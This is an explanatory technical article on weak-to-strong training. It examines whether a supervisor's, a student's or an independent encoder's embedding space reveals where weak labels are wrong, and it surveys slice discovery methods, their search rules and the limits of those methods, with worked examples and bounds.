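# Which model's embedding space reveals where a weak supervisor's labels are wrong?

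## What is an error region, and whose embedding space could show it?

In weak-to-strong training, a less capable model, the weak supervisor, labels a large pool of inputs, and a more capable model, the strong student, trains on those labels. Researchers study it mainly as a stand-in for a future in which people will have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set up the standard experiment. They fine-tuned a small language model on correct labels, had it label a fresh set of examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on the result. For comparison they also trained the large model on correct labels, which gave them a ceiling. Their score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

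$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}$$

A score of 0 means that the student does no better than its supervisor, and a score of 1 means that it does as well as it would have with correct labels. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2. On predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered about a tenth. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues have since reached 0.97 on a preference dataset with methods devised by a team of AI agents. Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after a week of tuning earlier methods by hand. The problem is still open, because another of the agents' methods gave no clear gain in Anthropic's production training.

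A weak label is one given by the weak supervisor, and it may be wrong. A gold label is one that people have good reason to trust, for example because an expert checked it. Burns and colleagues' students train without gold labels. We add a small gold set to their setup, perhaps a few hundred inputs out of many thousands, and examine how much those labels can reveal about where the weak labels are wrong.

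### Why the location of errors matters

Labelling errors can be random, or they can be systematic, as when a language model consistently misclassifies certain topics or does worse on certain styles of writing (*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, 2026). Burns and colleagues describe their weak supervisors' errors as "instance-dependent", meaning that the chance of an error depends on the input.

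An average error rate can hide where the errors are concentrated. Suppose a weak supervisor labels 10,000 product reviews, half positive and half negative, and gets 10% of each class wrong, so a table of errors by class shows nothing unusual. Suppose also that 1,000 of the reviews are sarcastic, split evenly between the classes, and that 550 of the 1,000 errors fall on them. The supervisor is then wrong on 55% of the sarcastic reviews, which is worse than chance, and on 5% of the rest. Someone who knew this could set aside the sarcastic reviews and halve the error rate on the remaining 90% of the pool.

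Real cases look much the same. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a classifier that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.87. On patients with a chest drain it was 0.94, and on patients without one 0.77. A drain is the usual treatment for a collapsed lung, so the classifier did worst on the untreated patients, for whom a miss is most dangerous. Since 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set came with a drain, the easy cases dominated the average. A separate figure for each diagnosis would not have helped either, because both groups have the same diagnosis. (Sometimes it does help: *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*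 (2026) describes failures that follow whole diagnoses.)

The pattern of the errors also affects what the student learns. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), 3.5% wrong labels lower accuracy by 0.1 percentage points if the errors are symmetric, and by 1.3 points if they swap a label for one that is easily confused with it. Both figures are interpolated, and the errors depend more on the label than on where the input lies, so this is only a related case. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a more general result for students that learn linearly under squared loss. In their smallest example, the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, because the student filters out the largest errors when they point in a direction it cannot represent. Li and Cai also construct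 two situations that call for opposite decisions about which supervisor to trust, but that can be told apart only with gold labels, however much unlabelled data is available.

### Embeddings, distance and regions

An embedding is the list of numbers by which a model represents an input, usually the activations of one of its last layers. A list of 500 numbers is a point in a space of 500 dimensions, so one can measure how far apart two inputs lie. If $\phi(x)$ is the embedding of input $x$, the simplest distance is

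$$d(x, x') = \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert$$

A cluster is a group of points that lie closer to one another than to the rest. Distances between raw inputs help little in finding clusters, since two photographs of the same dog can differ in nearly every pixel. In the embedding spaces of models trained on images with text, small distances reflect similar meaning, as *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) notes.

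Which reviews count as similar depends on the model. A small sentiment classifier may place a sarcastic rave next to sincere raves because they share vocabulary, while a model with broader training may place it among other sarcastic reviews. The same 550 errors would then cluster together in the broader model's embedding space but be thinly scattered in the small classifier's.

An *error slice* is a group of inputs that share a recognisable property and on which a model errs unusually often. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma et al., 2022) requires that the model perform worse on the slice than elsewhere by more than a margin $\epsilon$, set at 10 points of accuracy for the models trained in the study. The paper distinguishes three kinds of slice by cause. Rare slices come from having few training examples of some kind, correlation slices from reliance on a misleading cue such as the chest drain,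 and noisy-label slices from wrong labels in the model's own training data. An *error region*, by contrast, is a part of a particular embedding space where the weak labels are often wrong. Sarcasm is an error slice for the review classifier regardless of the embedding space, but whether sarcastic reviews fill an error region depends on the space.

### From a gold set to a suspect region

The task then runs as follows.

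1. Compare the weak label with the gold label for every input in the gold set, and mark the disagreements.
2. Compute the embedding of each of these inputs with the chosen model.
3. Search the space for regions where the marks are dense. An algorithm that does this without being told which properties to look for is a slice discovery method.
4. Embed the unlabelled pool with the same model and flag every input that lands in such a region. One can then drop its weak label, give it less weight, or pay for a gold label.

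A gold set of 200 reviews might contain about 20 sarcastic ones, 11 of them with wrong weak labels, and 180 others, about 9 of them with wrong labels. If an embedding space groups the sarcastic reviews together, a search can find a region of 20 points where 11 labels are wrong, compared with about one in twenty elsewhere. The region's estimated error rate of 55% is rough (its standard error is about 11 percentage points), but the difference is clearly too large to be chance. If the space instead scatters the sarcastic reviews evenly among the others, about one label in ten is wrong in every neighbourhood, and no search algorithm can recover the pattern.

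The supervisor must not have trained on the gold set. If it did, it will label a larger share of the gold set correctly than of the pool, and the map of its errors will miss some of the regions where it is wrong.

The other condition, on step 4, is that the region must be defined by the embedding and the weak label, which can be computed for every input, because the pool has no true labels. Eyuboglu and colleagues' method produces functions that use an input and its true label to determine whether the input belongs to the slice, which is reasonable for auditing a classifier on labelled test data. A published score for a slice discovery method may therefore overstate how well it would do on the pool.

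### Three candidate spaces

The supervisor's own embeddings are the most direct place to look for error regions, because the supervisor computes its labels from them. They also require no extra computation, since the supervisor has to process every input anyway. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict, from a weak language model's last-layer activations, whether the model's answer was correct. The network reached an AUC between 0.83 and 0.92, depending on the task, so the activations do carry information about errors. However, the network learned from labelled benchmarks such as MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and its success does not prove that the errors cluster tightly enough to be found with 200 gold labels.

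Oakden-Rayner and colleagues addressed that question more directly by clustering the collapsed-lung cases by the classifier's own late-layer features. They found drains in 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. The same procedure on a set of bone X-rays gave two clusters with nearly the same mix of cases. One reason to expect such failures is that training teaches a network to ignore some variation in its inputs. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) argue in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* that this discarded variation often causes the errors.

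If the supervisor lacks the distinction that sets its errors apart, the student may have it. Burns and colleagues expected weak-to-strong training to work because a strong pretrained model should already represent the task well, so the supervisor only has to bring out what is there. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) formalize this in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, treating fine-tuning as fitting a linear function on fixed embeddings. In their analysis, the harm from weak labels depends on how much of what the main directions of the weak model's embeddings leave out is covered by those of the strong model. The student picks up errors that fall in this overlap. Their theorem is about the student's accuracy, not about finding errors, but it suggests that a search of the student's embeddings has some hope of finding the errors it can absorb this way, because those embeddings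 can express them.

Overlap Density, one of the methods from Wen and colleagues' agents, gives some practical support for using the student's embedding space. It checks whether each example's weak label agrees with those of its nearest neighbours in that space, combines this with three other signals into a score, and trains the student on the best-scoring half of the data. It recovered 0.75 of the gap. But because the score includes other signals and the method uses no gold labels to locate errors, the result shows that the student's space is useful for choosing data, not that the supervisor's errors form regions in it.

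The third candidate is an independent encoder, a pretrained model that is neither supervisor nor student. For images, the usual choice is CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text. An independent encoder shares the supervisor's blind spots only by coincidence, and it can be used even when the supervisor is available only through an interface that returns labels. In *Shoring Up the Foundations*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 embeddings for text and CLIP embeddings for video. They divided the embedding space into parts and estimated the accuracy of several weak label sources separately in each. They also extended the sources' votes to nearby inputs. Together, the two steps beat ordinary weak supervision by an average of 14.1 points over six tasks.

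Their theory also requires that, for a given true label, the probability of a source voting one way differ between two inputs by at most $K$ times the distance between them. The whole approach depends on this condition. When $K$ is small, neighbouring inputs have similar error rates, so what one learns at a gold input holds for the inputs around it. Chen and colleagues compared encoders on one video task and found that CLIP's space was smoother than those of two image classifiers, and much more useful than raw pixels. They did not try the weak sources' own embeddings, and many of the sources were simple rules that had none. They also inferred accuracies from how often the sources agree, which requires at least three sources, whereas the problem here has one supervisor and a gold set.

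Most experiments on slice discovery bear on only two of the three candidates. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) surveys six methods, of which three search the embeddings of the classifier under study and the others use CLIP or some other model. There is no student because these methods audit a single classifier, and no other model is trained on its output. Their results carry over to a weak supervisor by a fairly close analogy, since a weak supervisor is also a classifier whose labels are checked against better ones. None of the works above compares all three spaces on the same supervisor.

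### What counts as a good answer

A region is worth acting on if the weak labels inside it are wrong much more often than elsewhere. Its inputs should also share a recognisable property, because a random handful of misclassified inputs has an error rate of 100% but doesn't help predict which other inputs are mislabelled. Together, the regions should cover most of the errors, because acting on a region of ten reviews barely changes the pool, even if every label in it is wrong.

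Last, the region has to predict errors on inputs that weren't used to find it. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people. A method that returns only the misclassified 10% would suggest that the classifier always fails on such pictures. *HiBug2* (2025) says that earlier work often overlooks predicting errors beyond the data used for the search, but for weak labels that prediction is the whole purpose of the search.

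Researchers measure success by planting slices in a model, or choosing ones they already know, and checking whether a method finds them. Eyuboglu and colleagues use precision-at-10. For a discovered group $G$ and a true slice $S$,

$$\text{precision-at-10} = \frac{|\,\text{ten highest-ranked inputs of } G \,\cap\, S\,|}{10}$$

taking the best-matching group for each true slice. This rewards a recognisable property and ignores coverage. A method that ranks ten sarcastic reviews at the top gets full marks whatever it does with the other 990.

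Plumb and colleagues' measures take coverage into account. Let the true slices be $S_1, \dots, S_M$ and the discovered groups $G_1, \dots, G_K$. A group belongs to a slice if at least a share $\lambda_p$ of its members lie in the slice. The recall of a slice is the share of it that the groups belonging to it cover between them. Then

$$\text{discovery rate} = \frac{\text{number of slices with recall} \geq \lambda_r}{M}$$

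$$\text{false discovery rate} = \frac{\text{number of groups that belong to no slice}}{K}$$

They set both thresholds at 0.8 for synthetic images and lowered them to 0.5 for photographs, where the task is harder, so discovery rates from the two settings are not directly comparable.

Suppose a method returns three groups of reviews. The first has 500 members, 450 of them sarcastic. The second has 450 members, 400 of them sarcastic reviews that aren't in the first group. The third is a random 300. At thresholds of 0.8, the first two groups belong to the sarcasm slice and together cover 850 of its 1,000 members, so the discovery rate is 1. The third group doesn't belong to any slice, so the false discovery rate is one in three.

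Computing the false discovery rate requires a complete list of the model's true slices, so Plumb and colleagues could compute it only on synthetic images. Someone with a real pool has no such list, but can hold back part of the gold set from the search and measure each region's error rate on that part. However, half of a gold set of 200 would contain only about ten sarcastic reviews.

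## How does slice discovery search an embedding space?

A slice discovery method takes points in an embedding space, some marked as errors, and returns a few regions. Plumb and colleagues divide this task into three choices: which model supplies the embedding, whether to reduce the number of dimensions before searching, and what rule picks out the regions.

Three of the six methods that Plumb and colleagues compare, including their own PlaneSpot, search the classifier's own embeddings. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) describes GEORGE, a 2020 method that clusters the classifier's late-layer activations. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2021) describes Spotlight, which searches the same kind of space for one region of high error at a time.

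The other three use another model's embedding space. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou's *Multiaccuracy* (2018) uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns without labels to compress and reconstruct inputs. Kim and colleagues also tried the classifier's own last two layers, but the VAE worked best. They suggest that a network trained only to predict well may keep less information about attributes such as race and gender. Singla, Nushi and colleagues' *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020) builds its method, Barlow, on an image classifier trained to withstand small adversarial changes to its inputs, because people find the features of such models easier to interpret. Domino uses CLIP for photographs, as does MCSD, a more recent method from Yu, Zou and colleagues' *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025).

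Some methods then reduce the number of dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions along which the data vary most. UMAP, t-SNE and scvis instead produce a map, usually in two dimensions, that is meant to keep neighbours together, with less emphasis on preserving large distances. The most common search rule is a Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as a set of overlapping clusters, each with its own centre and spread.

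| Method | Embedding | Reduction | Search rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiaccuracy | VAE | none | linear function that predicts the error |
| GEORGE | classifier's own | UMAP, or a single "loss" direction | Gaussian mixture within each true class |
| Spotlight | classifier's own | none | ball-shaped region with the highest average loss |
| Barlow | adversarially trained classifier | the 20 features most informative about errors | shallow decision tree |
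| Domino | CLIP, or a medical equivalent | PCA to 128 dimensions | Gaussian mixture over embedding, true label and prediction |
| PlaneSpot | classifier's own | scvis to 2 dimensions | Gaussian mixture over map position and confidence |
| MCSD | CLIP for images, BERT for text | none | quadratic program on a nearest-neighbour graph |

As an alternative, *GH-ESD* (2025) proposes stating hypotheses about where a model fails and testing them statistically, but it notes that most methods still divide up an embedding space or combine preset attributes.

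### Domino's mixture model

A simple way to make clustering sensitive to errors is to append the classifier's loss on each input to that input's embedding as an extra coordinate, then run a standard clustering algorithm. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that this often fails, probably because the other coordinates outweigh the loss.

Domino therefore models the labels separately. It assumes that every labelled input belongs to one of 25 hidden groups. Group $j$ has a share $p_j$ of the data, a Gaussian cloud in the embedding space with centre $\mu_j$ and spread $\Sigma_j$, a distribution $P_j$ over true labels and a distribution $Q_j$ over the classifier's predictions. For inputs with embeddings $z_i$, true labels $y_i$ and predictions $\hat{y}_i$, Domino chooses the groups that maximize

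$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{j=1}^{25} p_j \,\mathcal{N}(z_i;\, \mu_j, \Sigma_j)\; P_j(y_i)^{\gamma}\; Q_j(\hat{y}_i)^{\gamma}$$

With a weak supervisor, $\hat{y}_i$ is the weak label and $y_i$ is the gold label. The fitting algorithm, expectation-maximization, alternates between estimating how likely each input is to belong to each group and re-estimating each group from its likely members.

The exponent $\gamma$ sets how much the labels count relative to the position. Suppose two groups have equal size and spread, and 90% of the predictions are positive in one and 10% in the other. A positive prediction then favours the first group by 9 to 1. With $\gamma = 1$, an input offsets this if its squared distance to the other group's centre is smaller by 4.4, with distance measured in standard deviations. That is a small difference in 128 dimensions, where the typical squared distance from an input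 to its own group's centre is about 128. With $\gamma = 10$, the value Eyuboglu and colleagues use, the difference has to be 44.

They advise lowering $\gamma$ when the groups look incoherent and raising it when the groups contain too few errors. When Plumb and colleagues tuned Domino on 20 synthetic cases, its discovery rate was 0.48 at $\gamma = 5$, 0.72 at 10 and 0.60 at 20.

Domino's 25 groups cover the whole space, including the parts where the classifier does well, so Domino returns only the worst groups. It ranks them by the gap between their predictions and their true labels, $\sum_c |Q_j(c) - P_j(c)|$, where $c$ runs over the classes. This gap can be zero even when the error rate is high, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose the 1,000 sarcastic reviews from the earlier example are half positive and half negative, and the supervisor gets 275 wrong in each class. All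 1,000 reviews as a single group have a gap of zero. A group of only the 275 negative reviews labelled positive has a gap of 2, the maximum.

The ranking works only if each group contains mostly one type of error. Domino encourages this by starting every group in one cell of the confusion matrix, the table that crosses true labels with predictions. With two classes the table has four cells, so at least six groups start in each. Eyuboglu and colleagues first tried starting from clusters of the embeddings alone, but the resulting groups mixed false positives with true positives.

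### Other search rules

Spotlight ignores the regions where the classifier does well. It places a ball in the embedding space, with centre $\mu$ and precision $\tau$ (a higher $\tau$ means a smaller ball), and gives each input a weight that falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the edge. It then moves and resizes the ball to find

$$\max_{\mu,\,\tau}\; \frac{\sum_i k_i\, \ell_i}{\sum_i k_i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i k_i \geq S, \qquad k_i = \max\left(1 - \tau \lVert z_i - \mu \rVert^2,\; 0\right)$$

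where $\ell_i$ is the classifier's loss on input $i$. Without the minimum size $S$, the ball would shrink onto the single worst input. D'Eon and colleagues tried sizes from 0.1% to 10% of the data and settled on 2% for images and 5% for everything else. The smallest balls held inputs with nothing visible in common, and the largest took in too much. To find another region, they lower the loss of the inputs already covered and search again.

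One of their tests used 20,000 Amazon reviews and a sentiment classifier trained only on English. The first region contained reviews in Spanish, which the classifier consistently labelled negative, and the second contained long-winded reviews of novels. By contrast, almost all the individual reviews with the highest loss had a star rating that contradicted the text, so the mistake was in the reference label. Searching for regions rather than single errors therefore gives some protection against stray mistakes in a gold set.

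GEORGE clusters inputs before using the classifier's errors. It takes the inputs of one true class at a time, maps their activations with UMAP, and fits Gaussian mixtures with two to ten clusters. It keeps the number of clusters with the best silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the next nearest. On some datasets, Sohoni and colleagues replaced UMAP with a single number, the component of the activations at right angles to the decision boundary. They concede that this does little more than pick the inputs the classifier got wrong or nearly wrong.

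GEORGE handles each class separately, so it can't find a region that spans several classes. Spotlight found such regions on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. One held tools of many kinds, and another held dogs. D'Eon and colleagues also compared the two methods on a classifier that guesses gender from faces. Judging by eye, they found that Spotlight's regions included one of faces in profile and one of young children, while the faces in each of GEORGE's worst clusters had little in common besides their label.

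For each true class, PlaneSpot reduces the embedding to two dimensions with scvis, adds the classifier's confidence in that class as a third coordinate, and fits a Gaussian mixture. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise against adding confidence to an embedding, but here it has only two other coordinates to compete with, so it still affects the clustering. In Plumb and colleagues' tuning runs, the discovery rate was 0.57 without the confidence and 0.95 with a small weight on it. PlaneSpot ranks its clusters by their error rate times their number of errors, which favours large clusters with high error rates.

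MCSD replaces clouds and balls with a graph. Yu and colleagues link each input to its ten nearest neighbours in the embedding space, setting $q_{ij} = 1$ if $j$ is one of the neighbours of $i$ and 0 otherwise. They then give every input a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and solve

$$\max_{w}\; \sum_i w_i\, \ell_i + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{j} w_i w_j\, q_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i w_i \leq \alpha n$$

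The first sum rewards high loss, and the second rewards choosing inputs that are neighbours of one another. The slice is the $\alpha n$ inputs with the largest weights, where $\alpha$ is 1% or 5% depending on dataset size. Removing this slice and running the program again gives a second one.

If $\lambda = 0$, the program picks the inputs with the highest loss. Yu and colleagues tried this on photographs of blond people, whose hair colour the classifier got right 76% of the time. When they applied the slice to new photographs, the classifier's accuracy there was 28%. With $\lambda = 0.8$ it was 18%, so giving some weight to coherence found more errors among new inputs, which is what a search for wrong weak labels needs. At $\lambda = 3$ the accuracy was 45%, so giving coherence too much weight undid the gain.

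### How the result depends on the space

All the rules that use distance are biased towards the directions in which the embedding varies most. The average squared distance between two random inputs is twice the sum of the variances along all the directions of the space, so the directions with the most variance largely determine which inputs are close. Suppose the type of product accounts for 30% of the variance in a space of review embeddings, and sarcasm for 1%. The neighbours of a sarcastic kettle review will then mostly be other kettle reviews, even if one direction perfectly separates sarcastic reviews from sincere ones.

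Spotlight is the most vulnerable to this, because its ball has the same radius in every direction. Domino estimates a separate variance for each direction in each group, which helps, but it applies PCA first whenever the embedding is large. If a slice makes up a share $p$ of the data and lies a distance $\delta$ from the rest along some direction, it adds $p(1-p)\delta^2$ to the variance in that direction. That is $0.09\,\delta^2$ for a slice with 10% of the data and about $0.01\,\delta^2$ for one with 1%. PCA drops the directions with the least variance, so it is most likely to discard those that mark rare slices.

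When Plumb and colleagues tried different dimensionality reduction methods in PlaneSpot, PCA did worst. On synthetic images the discovery rate was 0.70 with PCA, 0.85 with scvis and 0.86 with t-SNE. On photographs it was 0.33 with PCA and 0.48 with both scvis and t-SNE. All of these reduce the space to two dimensions, while Domino keeps 128. But keeping more dimensions isn't always better, since scvis with 16 dimensions reached only 0.53 on the synthetic images.

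Yu and colleagues give a related reason for using a graph. In CLIP's space, photographs of blond men have a higher variance than photographs of blond people in general, even though blond men are the narrower category. But the narrower category was always more compact when measured by the number of links between neighbours. The graph makes the size of distances less important, but distances still determine which photographs are neighbours.

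Barlow avoids the problem of scale because each split in its decision tree compares one feature with a threshold. Its results do depend on which features the space has. On pictures of purses, one feature that responds to buckles was enough to find a group with more errors. The classifier's error rate was 42% where that feature was weak, compared with 31% overall. If no single feature tracks the property behind the errors, the tree needs many splits to isolate it.

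Small slices also tend to disappear into larger groups. Sohoni and colleagues noticed that standard clustering often missed small clusters even when they were well separated, so GEORGE splits every cluster into five and keeps the parts that score better on their own. Spotlight's minimum size causes a similar problem. In Plumb and colleagues' tuning runs, Spotlight's discovery rate was 0.88 when the minimum was 1% or 2% of the data, but below 0.5 when it was 0.5% or 4%. The right minimum depends on the slices, which are not known in advance.

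Slice discovery is harder with a small gold set. The smaller of Yu and colleagues' two searches for hair-colour errors used 3,056 labelled images. With 200 gold labels, Domino would have to estimate the centre and spread of each of its 25 groups in 128 dimensions from an average of eight members. Spotlight's 2% of the gold set would be four inputs.

The opposite failure is to merge separate slices. Plumb and colleagues checked where the images from each method's missed synthetic slices had ended up. For PlaneSpot, 57% were in groups that merged several true slices, compared with 33% to 39% for the other three methods they tested (Barlow, Domino and Spotlight). In eight of the ten cases where PlaneSpot's merging was worst, the slices were easy to tell apart by eye on its maps, so the clustering was at fault, not the embedding. A low score for one combination of space and search rule is therefore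 weak evidence against the space.

Merging two error slices does little harm if the aim is only to flag wrong labels, since the labels in both are unreliable. Mixing an error slice with inputs that the classifier gets right is worse. In the same analysis, 44% of the missed images for Barlow were in groups where more than a fifth of the members belonged to no true slice. The figure was 42% for PlaneSpot, 24% for Domino and 4% for Spotlight.

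### True labels in the slicing functions

A slicing function determines whether a new input belongs to a discovered slice. Both Eyuboglu et al. and Yu et al. define it as a function of the input and its true label, which the unlabelled pool lacks.

The methods differ in how much they rely on the true label. Domino uses it to help assign inputs to groups, with the same weight ($\gamma = 10$) as the prediction. GEORGE and PlaneSpot need it to select which class's clusters to use, and PlaneSpot also needs it to select which class's confidence to add to the map. *CB-SLICE* (2026), which clusters a model's scores for human-named concepts, rewards groups whose members share the same true concept labels.

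Spotlight uses true labels only to compute the loss during its search. The search produces a ball with a fixed centre and radius, and checking whether a new input falls inside it requires only the input's embedding. Multiaccuracy's linear function also needs only the embedding. Barlow can group images by true class or by predicted class, and grouping by predicted class doesn't require true labels. For MCSD, Yu and colleagues extend a slice to new data by training a small network that takes only embeddings as input. However, they ran a separate search for each true class in their case studies, so one would still need to know an input's true class to choose the right network.

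Domino can be adapted by leaving out the factor for the true label. The probability that a pool input with embedding $z$ and weak label $\hat{y}$ belongs to group $j$ is then proportional to

$$p_j\, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_j, \Sigma_j)\; Q_j(\hat{y})^{\gamma}$$

The resulting region is less pure. With true labels, Domino can isolate the 275 negative sarcastic reviews that the supervisor labelled positive, all of whose weak labels are wrong. Without true labels, the best it can do is isolate all 500 sarcastic reviews that the supervisor labelled positive. The other 225 are in fact positive, so 55% of the weak labels in this larger group are wrong. GEORGE and PlaneSpot could likewise cluster by weak label instead of true class. But if the embedding is the supervisor's own, the weak label adds no information, because the supervisor computed it from that embedding.

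## Why can a supervisor's own embeddings hide its mistakes?

The supervisor's last layer $c$ computes the weak label from the embedding alone, $\hat{y} = c(\phi(x))$. Two inputs with the same embedding therefore get the same weak label. If their true labels differ, at least one of the two weak labels is wrong. Any calculation that uses only the embedding gives the same result for both inputs, so it can't show which.

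Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) use the same reasoning in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* to show that such an embedding is of little use for other tasks. Suppose a network is trained to sort ten kinds of image into two groups of five, and it maps every image to one of two points. A classifier given only those points can't name the right kind more than 20% of the time.

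Real inputs rarely have exactly the same embedding, so the argument is more useful as a statement about rates. Let

$$r(z) = P\big(\hat{y} \neq y \mid \phi(x) = z\big)$$

be the share of wrong weak labels among inputs with embedding $z$. A method that uses only the embedding can at best rank inputs by $r(z)$. This rate is usually high near the supervisor's decision boundary, so the supervisor's own space can at least show where it is unsure. The mistakes it hides are those that lie among correctly labelled inputs, far from the boundary.

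### Birds on the wrong background

This example simplifies Waterbirds, a benchmark in which photographs of birds are pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. A pool contains 500 waterbirds and 500 landbirds. The supervisor detects only the background, so it labels every bird on water a waterbird and every bird on land a landbird.

| Bird | Background | Number | Weak label | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
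| Waterbird | water | 450 | waterbird | yes |
| Waterbird | land | 50 | landbird | no |
| Landbird | land | 450 | landbird | yes |
| Landbird | water | 50 | waterbird | no |

The supervisor's embedding space contains 500 birds on water and 500 on land, with 50 mislabelled in each group. The space may also separate ponds from open sea, but if landbirds make up the same share of the birds on both, the error rate is still 10% in each, so no search will find a region where errors are more common.

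An embedding space that also separates inputs by species has four clusters, one for each row of the table, and in two of them every weak label is wrong. With a gold set of 200, about ten inputs would fall in each of these two clusters, and their weak labels would all contradict their gold labels. Swapping the weak labels throughout both clusters would then remove all 100 errors.

The supervisor's confidence doesn't reveal its mistakes either. The supervisor is right 90% of the time, so if it gives each of its labels a probability of 90%, its probabilities match its accuracy and it is calibrated. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (2025) shows that estimating a model's loss on each input better than the model itself does amounts to finding a group of inputs on which the model is miscalibrated. A program that has only the supervisor's predictions can't find such a group here. A program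 that also has a representation that distinguishes species could, because the supervisor gives its labels a probability of 90% even in the two clusters where all of them are wrong.

### What the gold label adds

Among the 500 birds whose gold label is "waterbird", the supervisor's own embeddings place the 450 on water apart from the 50 on land, which perfectly separates its correct labels from its wrong ones. This works because the gold label supplies the species, the only information the embeddings lacked.

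The same holds for any classifier whose label depends only on its embedding. The embedding determines the weak label, which is wrong when it differs from the true label. Within a true class, the decision boundary therefore separates correctly labeled examples from mislabeled ones, however poor the embedding is.

A slice discovery method that clusters within each true class, as GEORGE and PlaneSpot do, could therefore score perfectly in the supervisor's own space, because both error slices would be present with nothing else mixed in. On the unlabelled pool, however, the slice "waterbirds on land" becomes "birds on land", where 10% of the weak labels are wrong, the same rate as everywhere else. A good score for the supervisor's own features in a test that uses true labels is thus weak evidence that they would reveal wrong labels in the pool.

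### What a gap in accuracy guarantees

Sohoni and colleagues argue for using the classifier's own embeddings. If two groups within a true class have the same distribution of embeddings, no method can tell them apart in that space. But the classifier must also do equally well on both groups, because its prediction is a fixed function of the embedding. So if it does worse on one group, the two groups must have different distributions of embeddings.

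They support this with a numerical example, and it is easy to turn into a bound. Let $A$ and $B$ be two groups of inputs that all have the true label $y$, and let $P_A$ and $P_B$ be the distributions of their embeddings. The total variation distance between these distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any one region $S$ of the space:

$$\text{TV}(P_A, P_B) = \sup_{S}\, \lvert P_A(S) - P_B(S) \rvert$$

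It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The bound is

$$\lvert \text{acc}(A) - \text{acc}(B) \rvert \;\leq\; \text{TV}(P_A, P_B)$$

To prove it, let $R$ be the region of the space that the last layer labels $y$. Every input in both groups has the true label $y$, so the supervisor is right about an input exactly when the input's embedding lies in $R$. The two accuracies are therefore $P_A(R)$ and $P_B(R)$, and the gap between them can't exceed the largest difference between $P_A$ and $P_B$ over all regions.

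If an input is equally likely to come from either group, the best guess of its group based on its embedding is right with probability $(1 + \text{TV})/2$. In Sohoni and colleagues' example, the classifier is right on 90% of one group and 60% of the other, so TV is at least 0.3 and the best guess is right at least 65% of the time. Assigning every correctly classified input to the first group and every misclassified one to the second is right 65% of the time. Of the correctly classified inputs, 60% come from the first group, and of the misclassified ones, 80% come from the second.

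The supervisor's accuracy is 100% for waterbirds on water and 0% for waterbirds on land, so the bound implies that these two groups can't overlap at all in the supervisor's space, and they don't. But correcting the labels of the birds on land requires separating the waterbirds there from the landbirds there. The accuracies for these two groups are also 0% and 100%, yet their embeddings have the same distribution, so the distance between them is 0. The bound doesn't apply because the groups have different true labels, and for landbirds the supervisor is right when the embedding lies *outside* $R$.

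The bound also does not cover an error slice that contains several classes. Suppose the embedding of the review classifier in the earlier example records only whether the wording is positive. Half of the 1,000 sarcastic reviews and half of the 9,000 others have positive wording, so the two groups have identical embedding distributions, although the supervisor is right on 45% of the sarcastic reviews and 95% of the others. The bound does hold among the reviews that are truly negative. In that class, 55% of the sarcastic reviews and 5% of the others have positive wording, so the distance between the distributions is 0.5, which equals the gap in accuracy.

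Even within a true class, a small gap guarantees little. A gap of 10 points, the margin Eyuboglu and colleagues set for their trained models, guarantees a success rate of only 55%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Sohoni and colleagues' argument is a good reason to search a model's own features when the inputs have true labels, as they did for GEORGE, but it gives no assurance when those labels are missing.

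### Information and geometry

As with the sarcastic kettle reviews, an embedding can contain a distinction, such as species, that barely affects distances. Clustering can miss that distinction, but a probe (a small classifier trained on the embeddings with labels for the property in question) can still find it.

Birds can cluster by background in an embedding even when their species is almost perfectly readable from it. Suppose an embedding has 500 directions, with random variation of standard deviation 0.2 in each. One direction encodes species, with the two species' centres 1 apart, and another encodes background, with centres 10 apart. A threshold halfway between the species' centres sorts 99% of the birds correctly. But the squared distance between two birds on the same background averages 40 if they are of the same species and 41 if they are not, a difference smaller than the variation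 of about 2.5 from pair to pair. For birds on different backgrounds, the squared distance averages at least 140, so the visible clusters are land and water.

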